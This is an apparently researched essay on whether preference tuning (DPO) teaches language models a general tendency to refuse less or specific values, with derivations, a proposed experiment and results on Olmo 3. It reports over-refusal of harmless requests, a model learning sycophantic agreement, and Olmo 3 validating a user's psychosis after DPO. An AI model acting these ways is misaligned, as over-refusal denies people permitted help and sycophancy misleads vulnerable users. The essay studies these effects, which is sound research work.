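# What a language model learns from preference tuning: a general tendency to refuse less, or particular values that go with refusing less

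## What preference tuning is and what the dispute is about

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour answers of that kind. Afterwards the model often refuses fewer requests. It also gives different weight to things like candour, caution or the interests of people outside the conversation. It is an open question whether these are one change. The training may teach a general tendency to go along with requests, with the values shifting as a by-product, or it may teach particular values, some of which make refusals rarer.

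### From raw text to a chat model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the pretraining text runs to as much as 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, and it is about as likely to continue a harmful request as a recipe.

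The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, this stage used about 2.15 million prompts, some of them from collections built to teach safe behaviour. Preference tuning follows, using about 260,000 prompts, roughly one in ten of them from safety collections. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer may score highly, for example, because a program has confirmed that a calculation is correct.

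A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. The chosen answer might be "about six minutes, then straight into cold water", and the rejected answer might be a paragraph on how tastes in eggs differ. A model trained on many such pairs gives more direct answers.

In the original method, human labellers chose the better answer in each pair, but Olmo 3's developers mostly automated this step. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs take the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. Another 125,000 were labelled using a GPT model's judgements of several answers to each prompt, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations. In the Qwen pairs, the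 larger model's answer is always the chosen one, so nobody decided for each pair whether a refusal was the right response.

Pairs that developers build for one purpose can also teach a model something else. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that chosen answers tend to be much longer than rejected ones, and that models learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. So they filtered the chat data to keep the two answers within 100 tokens of each other in length. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* studies the same model family and reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (roughly, siding with the user whether or not the user is right) more than doubled after preference tuning.

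### What one training step does

The older way of using preference pairs takes two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to score chosen answers above rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The ideal solution to the reinforcement learning problem has a known mathematical form, and rearranging it expresses the reward of an answer through the chat model's own probabilities. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels, so the pairs can train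 the chat model directly, with no reward model in between. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and this is its loss, the number that training makes smaller:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer ($w$ for "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one ($l$ for "loser"). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from the start of tuning, normally the SFT checkpoint. The difference of their logarithms, $s(y)$, measures how much likelier $y$ has become since then, on a logarithmic scale. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between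 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is a margin, which measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since the start of training, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. The step then changes the parameters to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more, and pairs with a wide margin hardly count. For example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of only about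 0.14, and the weight on that pair has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.47.

Nothing else about the pair enters the calculation. The label records which answer won, and the formula has no place for a reason.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains alarming words that also appear in much worse questions. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put together 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They sorted answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as a reply that first calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it.

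The boundary between refusing and complying is blurry, and where a researcher draws it affects how many refusals are counted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed human raters to label an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give partial answers, which help as far as safety allows but leave out details someone could use to cause harm. So a model can refuse less often without becoming more likely to give dangerous details.

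Comparisons of finished models conflict on whether refusal is a single tendency that is stronger in some models than in others. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 systems, which is what a single tendency would produce. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models and found almost no relation between how often a model refuses benign prompts and how often it produces unsafe content for toxic ones (r = −0.032). A single tendency should give a strongly negative correlation. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and answered 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully, while Airavata 7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still answered 11.70% of toxic ones harmfully.

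The two results come from different models and different measures, and a few badly calibrated models like Airavata can obscure a correlation across 21 models. Neither result directly shows what one round of preference tuning does to one model. Refusal of harmless requests and refusal of harmful ones could be separate in principle and still decrease together in a given training run.

### How a value becomes measurable

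In this research, a "value" is a consideration that sways a model's answer when no single answer is correct. The term implies nothing about what, if anything, the model cares about inwardly.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured values by setting them against each other. They started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in real conversations with Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write user requests that force a trade-off between the values in each pair. One request, for an exciting story without a moral lesson about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, pits responsible creativity against moral instruction. Claude 4 Opus then wrote possible answers to each request, ranging from 0 (extremely opposed to the value being measured) to 6 (extremely favourable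 to it), and a judge model matched each real answer to a point on that scale.

A 2026 post, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, used scores of this kind to rank values. It used 43,960 of the requests and grouped the values into 265 broader ones. When two values are compared in an answer, the one with the higher score wins. A statistical model like those used to rate chess players then converts the wins and losses into one number per value.

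For some values, the top-rated answer on this scale is usually a refusal. For instance, the answer that shows the most respect for intellectual property rights may be one that declines the request. The refusal score of a value is the share of its top-rated answers that are refusals. A model that merely stops refusing will tend to score lower on every value with a high refusal score, even if its answers favour those values as much as before whenever refusing is not at issue.

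### The two accounts

On the broad-trait account, preference tuning changes one general tendency, such as refusing less, and this changes the measured values. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) comes closest to stating this outright. It attributes most of the change in Olmo 3's values during DPO to a lower propensity to refuse.

On the specific-value account, preference tuning changes particular values, which in turn change how often the model refuses. For example, a model that learns to rank the user's freedom to decide above a bystander's convenience will refuse fewer requests where the two conflict.

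A single training pair can fit both. Suppose a user has borrowed her brother's car and scratched it. She wants a short message asking him to lend it for another week, with no mention of the scratch. The chosen answer writes the message. The rejected answer declines, on the grounds that her brother has a right to know. A model could take any of these lessons from the pair:

- Refuse less. One answer complies and the other does not, which is the most conspicuous difference between them.
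- Respect the user's autonomy. What she tells her brother, and when, is her own business.
- Care less about third parties. The brother loses out, and the answer that took his side is the rejected one.
- Write short personal messages when people ask for them. The lesson might stop there.

The list is incomplete (candour could be added), and a model could learn several of these values at once. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) labels data in a way that allows for this overlap. For each of 66 values, a language model estimates the probability that a judge aligned to that value would prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or have no preference. For the pair about the car, a judge aligned to autonomy would presumably prefer one answer and a judge aligned to honesty the other, while judges aligned to many of the remaining values would have no preference. These labels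 describe what a model could learn from a pair, but they don't show what it actually learns.

### Where the question came up

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had learnt to validate a user's psychosis. The paper looks for the source with data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a behaviour. The highest-scoring pair preferred an answer that did not refuse, while the lowest-scoring pair preferred a refusal. The data contained examples of both kinds, so the question is why the model learnt to comply.

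They offer two explanations. The test prompt may have resembled the complying pair more than the refusing one, or the model may have picked up a general trait of being helpful and not refusing. The second explanation is a version of the broad-trait account. The first differs somewhat from the specific-value account, because a model that had learnt to value autonomy should show it even on prompts that look nothing like the training data.

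### Something shallower than a value, or deeper than refusal

The model may therefore learn only how to respond to prompts close to those in training. This fits neither account well, since both assume that it learns something general. Studies of training models to refuse provide some support for this possibility. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training teaches models to associate refusal with phrases in the harmful training requests, including innocuous phrases, which then trigger refusals of harmless questions.

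There is also a mathematical reason to take the idea seriously. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) worked out how training pairs change the margin on a prompt outside the training data, using a simplified model with one-token answers. Each pair has more influence when the model's internal representations of the two prompts are more similar. If only closely related prompts have similar representations, the effect of training stays among them. If the representations of nearly all requests share a large common component, training on one request could affect the rest, and the result could look just like a general trait.

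The other neglected possibility is that tuning changes a general "safety" factor, and that refusing less is only one effect. A model might become less cautious overall, making it less likely to suggest seeing a doctor and more likely to help with a reckless plan, as well as less likely to refuse. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suggests something similar, because changes in values still tracked refusal scores, though less closely, in a version of the test designed to contain no refusals. Showing that a model learnt more than "refuse less" therefore does not establish that it learnt specific values, because a different general tendency could explain all the changes.

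The answer determines which training data a developer should examine. If preference tuning mainly teaches a general tendency to refuse less, the developer should look at the balance of refusing and complying across the whole dataset, and adding a small batch of careful pairs about candour may do little to offset that balance. If the lessons are specific or local, the developer has to find the particular pairs responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did this for a harmful form of compliance that an earlier Olmo model learned during DPO.

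## What the training objective leaves undecided

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on the margin by which training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out, but any difference between them can widen the margin, and the loss is the same whichever difference does so. On the pair about the scratched car, a model that has learnt only to comply and a model that has learnt only to respect the user's autonomy can have the same loss.

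Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. If compliance and autonomy go together in every pair, a million pairs are no better than one at showing which of them is preferred. What the model learns then depends on factors outside the loss, including how strongly it already represents each feature and how long training lasts. The effects of these two factors appear even in a model small enough to solve by hand.

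### Two features that always go together

Suppose two numbers describe every answer, one for how far it complies and one for how far it favours some value. The model scores an answer by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. Both weights start at zero. For a pair whose answers differ by $d_c$ in compliance and $d_v$ in the value, the margin $m$ and one step of gradient descent (which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) are

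$$m = w_c d_c + w_v d_v, \qquad (w_c, w_v) \leftarrow (w_c, w_v) + \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,(d_c, d_v)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the weights absorb the constant $\beta$.

Suppose the model represents compliance three times as strongly as the value, so the difference is (3, 1) in every pair. If the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3:1, and they keep that ratio however long training lasts. Many other weights would fit the data equally well. For example, weights of (1/3, 0) produce a margin of 1 from compliance alone, and weights of (0, 1) produce it from the value alone. Gradient descent reaches this margin at (0.3, 0.1), the smallest change to the weights that produces it.

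Testing each feature alone shows a larger imbalance. Two answers that differ only in compliance get a margin of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and two that differ only in the value get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The ratio is 9:1 because a feature's strength counts once when training sets its weight and again when the model applies that weight. Someone testing this model would probably conclude that it had learnt to comply, although nothing in the data favoured compliance over the value. If the model had represented the value more strongly than compliance, the same data would have produced the opposite result.

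Variety in the data can also favor a general tendency to comply over particular values. Suppose the chosen answer complies in every pair, and each of ten values is at issue in a tenth of the pairs. Even if all the features are equally strong, each training step moves the weight on compliance ten times as far as the weight on any one value, because every pair contributes to the weight on compliance and only a tenth contribute to the weight on each value. This ratio stays the same throughout training.

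### Exceptions to the pattern

Real datasets contain exceptions. Suppose that in 100 pairs with equally strong features, the chosen answer always favours the value but complies in only 90 pairs and declines in the other ten. At the first step every margin is 0, so every pair has the same influence. The average difference between chosen and rejected answers is 1 for the value and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for compliance, and the two weights move in that ratio. Early in training, the model has therefore learnt to comply almost as much as it has learnt the value.

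As training continues, the 90 regular pairs soon have wide margins and lose influence, so the ten exceptions matter more and hold back the weight on compliance. When a linear model can order every pair correctly, long training approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights. The margins here are $w_v + w_c$ for the regular pairs and $w_v - w_c$ for the exceptions. The smaller of the two is largest when $w_c$ is zero, so the maximum-margin solution puts all the weight on the value.

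Training approaches that limit very slowly. With small steps, the weight on compliance levels off at about 1.1, while the weight on the value keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. When the value's weight reaches 4, the weight on compliance is still 0.28 times as large. Reducing that ratio to 0.1 takes about a thousand times as much training.

Suppose the model also represents compliance three times as strongly as the value. The first step then changes the weights on the value and compliance in the ratio 1 to 2.4, which worsens the margins on the ten exceptions. The maximum-margin solution still puts all the weight on the value. Short training therefore favours features that are strong and frequent, while long training favours features without exceptions. The same data could support the broad-trait account after a brief run and the specific-value account after a very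 long one. If compliance had no exceptions and the value had ten, long training would favour compliance.

### Where the linear model misleads

The example has fixed features and no prompts. In a real network, training also changes the features, which may overlap, and what the model learns from one prompt may not carry over to another. The example also leaves out the answer the model would have given before tuning, which can affect how much a preference pair changes the model.

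A wider margin between the chosen and rejected answers also need not make the chosen answer more likely. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 10%. Training could raise the chosen answer to 50% and leave the rejected one at 10%, or it could cut the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio is five to one either way, so the loss is identical. But in the second case the total probability of all other answers rises from 80% to 94%, and the pair contains no information about what those answers are like. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and notes that methods of this kind often lower the probability of the example answers. A model trained to prefer compliance could therefore end up giving a third kind of answer, such as a partial one.

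Preference tuning may change how a model handles particular requests rather than gradually making it more compliant in general. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) models the later stages of training as learning to route each query to one of a fixed set of circuits, meaning procedures the model acquired in pretraining. A model might have one circuit for declining and several for helping, and tuning would change which requests go to each. The result would depend on which requests the model can tell apart, because training on pairs in which a refusal is the rejected response would also reduce refusals of any other request that the model represents identically.

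Zhao and colleagues also prove that comparisons have a limit that better data cannot remove. Labels record which answer is better but not by how much, so a rejected refusal gets the same label whether it was slightly unhelpful or a serious failure. In their simplest example, a model cannot distinguish three queries and has to use one circuit for all of them. Circuit A ranks first on two queries and last on the third. Circuit C ranks second on all three and has the highest total usefulness, yet the standard method picks A. They show that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some goal for which comparisons alone, even unlimited and error-free ones, lead to a badly suboptimal model. The possible shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. This is a worst-case result about how good the trained model is, so it doesn't favour either account.

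### What Im and Li prove about DPO

The earlier calculation by Im and Li, in which a pair has more influence on prompts with similar representations, is half of a larger result. Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, give the full equation for a model with one-token answers in which only the output layer changes:

$$\tau\,\dot r_j = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\,\big[(\mathbf{y}_{w,j}-\mathbf{y}_{l,j})\cdot(\mathbf{y}_{w,i}-\mathbf{y}_{l,i})\big]\,\big[g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big]$$

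Here $r_j$ is the margin on pair $j$, $\dot r_j$ is its rate of growth, $N$ is the number of training pairs and $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each bold $\mathbf{y}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the answer's token, and $g(x)$ is the model's final internal representation of the prompt. The first bracket measures how much the answers in two pairs overlap. It equals 2 if both pairs have the same chosen answer and the same rejected answer, and 0 if all four answers differ. The second bracket is the similarity between the prompts.

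The first bracket matters for refusals because refusals on unrelated subjects often open with the same few words, whereas helpful answers on unrelated subjects have little wording in common. If two pairs both reject the token "Sorry" and choose different answers, the bracket equals 1, so training on each pair reinforces what the model learns from the other whenever their prompts have positively related representations. Two pairs that express the same value through four different answers have no effect on each other. In this simplified model, what the model learns about refusing therefore generalizes more easily than what it learns about values, which gives the broad-trait account some theoretical support. That support is limited because real answers have many tokens. Im and Li also derive an equation for longer answers, but it has extra terms and they offer no guarantee for it.

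Im and Li's main theorems concern a dataset that covers $K$ values equally. For each value, the prompts that agree with it and the prompts that oppose it form two clusters on opposite sides of a common centre. The directions of different values are at right angles, every prompt shares a common component, and there is little scatter within a cluster. With $Q$ training prompts from each cluster, Im and Li show that after a limited amount of training every training margin is positive, and the error rate on new prompts from the same distribution is at most $2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$. More values make learning harder, because margins grow at a rate proportional to $1/K$ and the number of samples needed per value grows with the logarithm of $K$. For ten values, they put that number at more than 875.

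They tested the theory on Anthropic's persona dataset, which asks a model whether it would say things like "I prefer to play it safe". In Llama 3.1 8B, representations of statements from different personas shared a large component, and the remaining parts were nearly at right angles to each other, as the theory assumes. When they trained the model on between one and 16 personas, margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training statements and new ones. The error on new statements rose almost linearly with the number of personas in models from three families.

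The experiments are better evidence for the trend than the theorem is. The error bound holds only with a certain probability, and in the simplified form that Im and Li give in their main text, that probability is at least

$$1 - 8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\big(-\min(c\sqrt{Q}/5,\; Q^{3/4}/256)\big)$$

for some positive constant $c$. With ten values and $Q$ at 875, this comes to less than minus 100 million, so it guarantees nothing. It rises above zero only when $Q$ is about 160,000 or more.

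Other conditions limit how much the theorem can help settle the dispute. It allows no token to recur more than one to four times across the answers, depending on the size of the common component, so it excludes a dataset that rejects the same stock refusal for dozens of values. A positive margin also means only that the model has moved towards the chosen answer. Im and Li point out that a model that was initially more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times likelier to give the rejected answer will still prefer it at the end of the training they analyse. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the threshold is about 59,000. Most importantly, the theorem covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, while the two accounts disagree about other kinds of prompts.

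The theory helps place real training between the short and long runs in the worked example. Im and Li analyze training only while margins are at most log 3, or about 1.1, because developers often fine-tune for only a few passes through the data. When the 90 regular pairs in the example reach that margin, the weight on compliance is still 0.74 times the weight on the value, close to the ratio of 0.8 at the first step. If preference tuning usually stops this early, how strong and frequent a feature is probably matters more than whether it has exceptions.

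### An experiment that separates a value from refusal

Sun and colleagues predicted changes in Olmo 3's values from the DPO data, then concluded that their method was probably detecting refusal. Researchers can distinguish a general tendency to refuse less from a particular value by using preference pairs in which compliance and the value vary independently. The Deep Value Benchmark separates a value from a surface feature in a similar way. For refusal, the natural design is a factorial experiment, which covers the combinations of compliance and the value.

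The experiment starts from prompts in which the value is at stake, with four answers to each. For the message about the borrowed car, with the user's autonomy as the value, the answers could be:

- a plain message, as she asked (complies, respects autonomy)
- the same message followed by a lecture on owing her brother the truth (complies, does not respect autonomy)
- a polite refusal to draft it that leaves the decision about the scratch to her (declines, respects autonomy)
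- a refusal on the grounds that her brother has a right to know (declines, does not respect autonomy)

These answers form four preference datasets with the same prompts. In the first, value and refusal differ together, and the plain message is preferred to the refusal about her brother's rights. In the second, only the value differs, and the plain message is preferred to the message with the lecture. In the third, only refusal differs, and the plain message is preferred to the polite refusal. In the fourth, value and refusal are opposed, and the polite refusal is preferred to the message with the lecture. A separate copy of one SFT checkpoint is trained on each dataset. A fifth copy is trained on pairs of plain messages with randomly assigned labels, to check what DPO does when there is nothing to learn.

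Training this many models is practical. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate DPO model for each value they studied, using a method that needs little compute and leaves most of the network's parameters unchanged.

Afterwards, one test measures how often the model refuses prompts unrelated to the value, such as the question about killing a Python process. The other measures which value the model favors when none of the available answers is a refusal. For example, a user asks for help planning to leave a stable job to paint, and the model can either help her plan the change as she asked or keep encouraging her to stay in the job. Researchers could use the scoring method from *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* for this second test if they first replaced the reference answers that are refusals.

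The table gives the predicted results for four things the model might learn: a general tendency to refuse less, particular values that go with refusing less, a lesson that applies only to prompts like those in training, or a different level of general caution. "Refusals" means refusals on unrelated prompts, and "value" means how often the model favors autonomy when none of the possible answers is a refusal.

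| What training changes | Value and refusal differ together | Only the value differs | Only refusal differs | Value and refusal opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to refuse | Refusals fall, value unchanged | No change | Refusals fall, value unchanged | Refusals rise, value unchanged |
| A particular value | Value rises, refusals unchanged | Value rises, refusals unchanged | No change | Value rises, refusals unchanged |
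| Responses to similar prompts only | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| General caution | Refusals fall, value rises | Refusals fall, value rises | Refusals fall, value rises | Refusals fall and value rises, or the reverse |

If the model learns to value autonomy specifically, it should refuse less only when autonomy bears on the request. The general-caution account predicts the most distinctive pattern, in which training pairs that differ only in refusal also change value choices, and pairs that differ only in the value also change refusals. When pairs set refusal and the value against each other, declining suggests more caution and leaving the decision to the user suggests less, so the outcome depends on which signal is stronger.

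### Results that would be ambiguous

The dataset in which value and refusal differ together is most like the original pair about the car, but it is the least informative. If refusals fall and the value rises, the model may have become less cautious, or it may have learnt the value and the tendency to refuse less separately, as the two-feature model did. Distinguishing these explanations requires the other datasets.

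If a model refused less after training on autonomy alone, the result would be hard to interpret. The model could have become less cautious, or it might be treating autonomy as relevant to every request, including harmless questions about computers. It would help to repeat the experiment with a value that has little bearing on refusing, such as playfulness, and to check other cautious behaviour, such as suggesting a doctor. A change in one related value would not be enough to establish a general factor, since Arora and colleagues point out that values are interrelated and training one can change behaviour on another.

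If neither test shows a change, the model may have learned something that applies only to prompts close to the training prompts, or the training may have been too weak. Testing the model on lightly reworded training prompts would distinguish these explanations, because even a narrow change in behavior should appear on them. A lack of change on the opposed dataset could also mean that two effects cancelled out.

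Training on pairs that differ only in the value could also increase refusals, even if no pair in the dataset contains one. The answers in each pair share most of their wording, and according to Im and Li's equations, the probabilities of heavily overlapping answers tend to rise or fall together. If both fall, other answers become more likely, and some of those may be refusals. Comparison with the fifth copy would catch part of this effect, but researchers should also read what the models write instead of relying on which of two answers they rank higher.

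Finally, the result may depend on when training stops. Real pairs never separate the features perfectly, so each dataset will contain exceptions, and their influence grows as training continues. Testing several checkpoints from each run would reveal a shift from one pattern to another. The value of $\beta$ matters for the same reason. Arora and colleagues tried four values between 0.01 and 0.9. In Im and Li's simplified model, margins initially grow in proportion to $\beta^2$, so at the same learning rate they grow 8,100 times as fast with $\beta = 0.9$ as with $\beta = 0.01$. Common optimisers rescale their steps and would narrow that gap considerably, but two laboratories running the same experiment with different settings could still stop at quite different points in the shift from frequent features to consistent ones.

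## Comparing a model before and after preference tuning

Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, so anyone can give the model the same test before and after preference tuning. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels did this with the 7-billion-parameter chat model at five points: after pretraining, after SFT on examples of step-by-step reasoning, after SFT for ordinary chat, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning.

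### From answers to a ranking

In the values test described earlier, each request comes with 14 example answers, seven for each of the two conflicting values. Suppose a student asks for the full text of a textbook chapter because she can't afford the book. Here intellectual property rights conflict with access to knowledge. The judge model might give a refusal 6 for intellectual property rights and 1 for access to knowledge, so the refusal would count as favoring intellectual property rights.

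The 265 values form 34,980 possible pairs, and there are only 43,960 requests, so the average pair meets just once or twice, too seldom for a direct comparison. But each value takes part in about 330 contests on average, and a Bradley-Terry model can combine the results. It gives every value $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

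For example, suppose candour beats autonomy in three comparisons out of four, and autonomy beats caution equally often. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, so the scores could be 1.1 for candour, 0 for autonomy and −1.1 for caution. The gap between candour and caution is then 2.2, and the model predicts that candour will beat caution nine times out of ten, even if the two are never compared directly.

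Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Suppose that after more training, caution loses to autonomy nine times in ten and to candour 27 times in 28, while candour beats autonomy as often as before. If the scores must still average zero, candour's becomes 1.46, autonomy's 0.37 and caution's −1.83. Candour and autonomy have both gone up, although the model handles conflicts between them as it did before. So when some values' scores rise and others fall, the cause may be a change in how the model treats just one value.

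### The path through training

The base model readily complies with harmful requests, and its ranking of values reflects that. SFT for chat raised safety-related values, such as trauma responsiveness and age and developmental appropriateness. DPO then lowered them and raised values such as goal orientation, luxury, and sexual freedom and pleasure. These two stages changed the ranking most, followed by SFT on reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning.

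SFT made the model safer and DPO then made it less safe, but a shortage of safety prompts doesn't explain the reversal. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, prompts from safety collections made up about 5% of the chat SFT data and about 10% of the DPO data. In SFT the model imitates the example answer, so it learns to refuse from good refusals. In DPO it learns little about declining from a pair in which both answers decline, however dangerous the request is, because what the answers share cancels out. Ettinger and colleagues found a similar mismatch when adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered the model's scores on coding benchmarks.

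Reinforcement learning may have changed so little because its prompts came from collections for instruction-following, mathematics, coding and chat, with no safety collection among them. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* suggests a different reason, that the rewards in this stage all depended on things that can be verified, such as whether a program runs correctly. That is less likely and can't be the whole explanation, because about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts were general chat, and a language model scored the answers to those, sometimes against a reference answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't explain the small change either, since Olmo 3's developers had removed the usual one.

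### Refusal scores in 12 other models

Sun, Conmy and Engels saw that values were moving in groups and looked for what the members of a group had in common, which led them to the refusal score. They then correlated the values' scores with their refusal scores for each of 12 frontier models that had already been tested. Claude models showed a strong positive correlation, meaning that the values they ranked highest were mostly ones that a refusal expresses well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed a strong negative correlation. For many of these models, one could therefore reconstruct much of the ranking from how readily the model refuses.

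The textbook example shows how this can happen without any change in a value. Suppose intellectual property rights are at stake in 100 requests and the model refuses 60 of them, so the value wins 60 contests and loses 40. After tuning, the model refuses only 50. The value's win rate drops from 60% to 50%, and if its opponents are evenly matched, its score relative to theirs drops from about 0.4 to 0. But in the 40 cases where the model complied all along, its answers may be word for word the same, including any reminders about copyright. With 265 values and a wide spread of refusal scores, a modest change in the model's refusal rate can rearrange the whole list.

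A high correlation doesn't prove that this happened, though. The refusal score also roughly measures how much a value has to do with safety, and a model that gives safety great weight would rank those values highly for that reason. Claude 4 Opus wrote the example answers, so the score also depends on how often Claude treats declining as the best way to honour a value. If Claude models tend to agree with each other about that, they will match the top-rated refusals more often than other companies' models, which could explain some of the contrast with Gemini and Grok.

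### A test with nothing to refuse

Sun, Conmy and Engels then rebuilt the test without refusals. They changed the instructions for generating it so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer the new requests and none of the new example answers was a refusal. Every value therefore has a refusal score of zero in this version, but they could still check whether values with high refusal scores in the original test moved together in the new one.

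With the milder requests, the correlation was weaker but still present, both for the rankings themselves and for the changes during training. The drop suggests that refusals had inflated the first result, and that part of what looked like a change in many values was a change in how often the model refused. In that respect, it supports the broad-trait account. The milder requests may also explain some of the drop, because a request that no one would refuse usually has less at stake.

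The remaining correlation is harder to explain. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* attributes it to an underlying "safety" factor, which amounts to the general caution described earlier. If that is right, Sun and colleagues were too quick to conclude in their earlier short paper that most of the change came from refusing less.

But there are other possibilities. Olmo may hesitate over requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, and a half-hearted answer could still score well on cautious values. Many of the 265 values also overlap in meaning. An answer that is sensitive to someone's trauma will usually score well on mental health sensitivity too, so a change in one narrow kind of care could change the scores for a dozen values. That would fit the specific-value account, provided the values that change are all close in meaning.

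An overall correlation across 265 values can't distinguish between these two explanations, but individual values could help. Intellectual property rights and trauma responsiveness have little in common except that honouring either can mean refusing a request. If both fell during DPO in the refusal-free test, a general drop in caution would be the better explanation. If trauma responsiveness and closely related values fell but intellectual property rights did not change, the shift would look more like a change in a particular value.

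### A study that found little movement

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that SFT sets a model's values and preference tuning rarely changes them. They trained the models themselves rather than using released checkpoints, starting from Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For SFT they used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. They then preference-tuned the models on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two popular datasets. They compared three algorithms: DPO, PPO (the older method, with a separate reward model) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy of the starting model.

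They measure a model's values by the stance it takes on contested questions. They took questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They averaged these estimates to get a profile for each topic.

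SFT changed the profiles substantially, and early in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its neutral share barely changed, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration.

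Preference tuning then had a smaller effect. The table gives the percentage-point changes that Bhatia and colleagues report for UltraFeedback, in the order support, neutral, oppose.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
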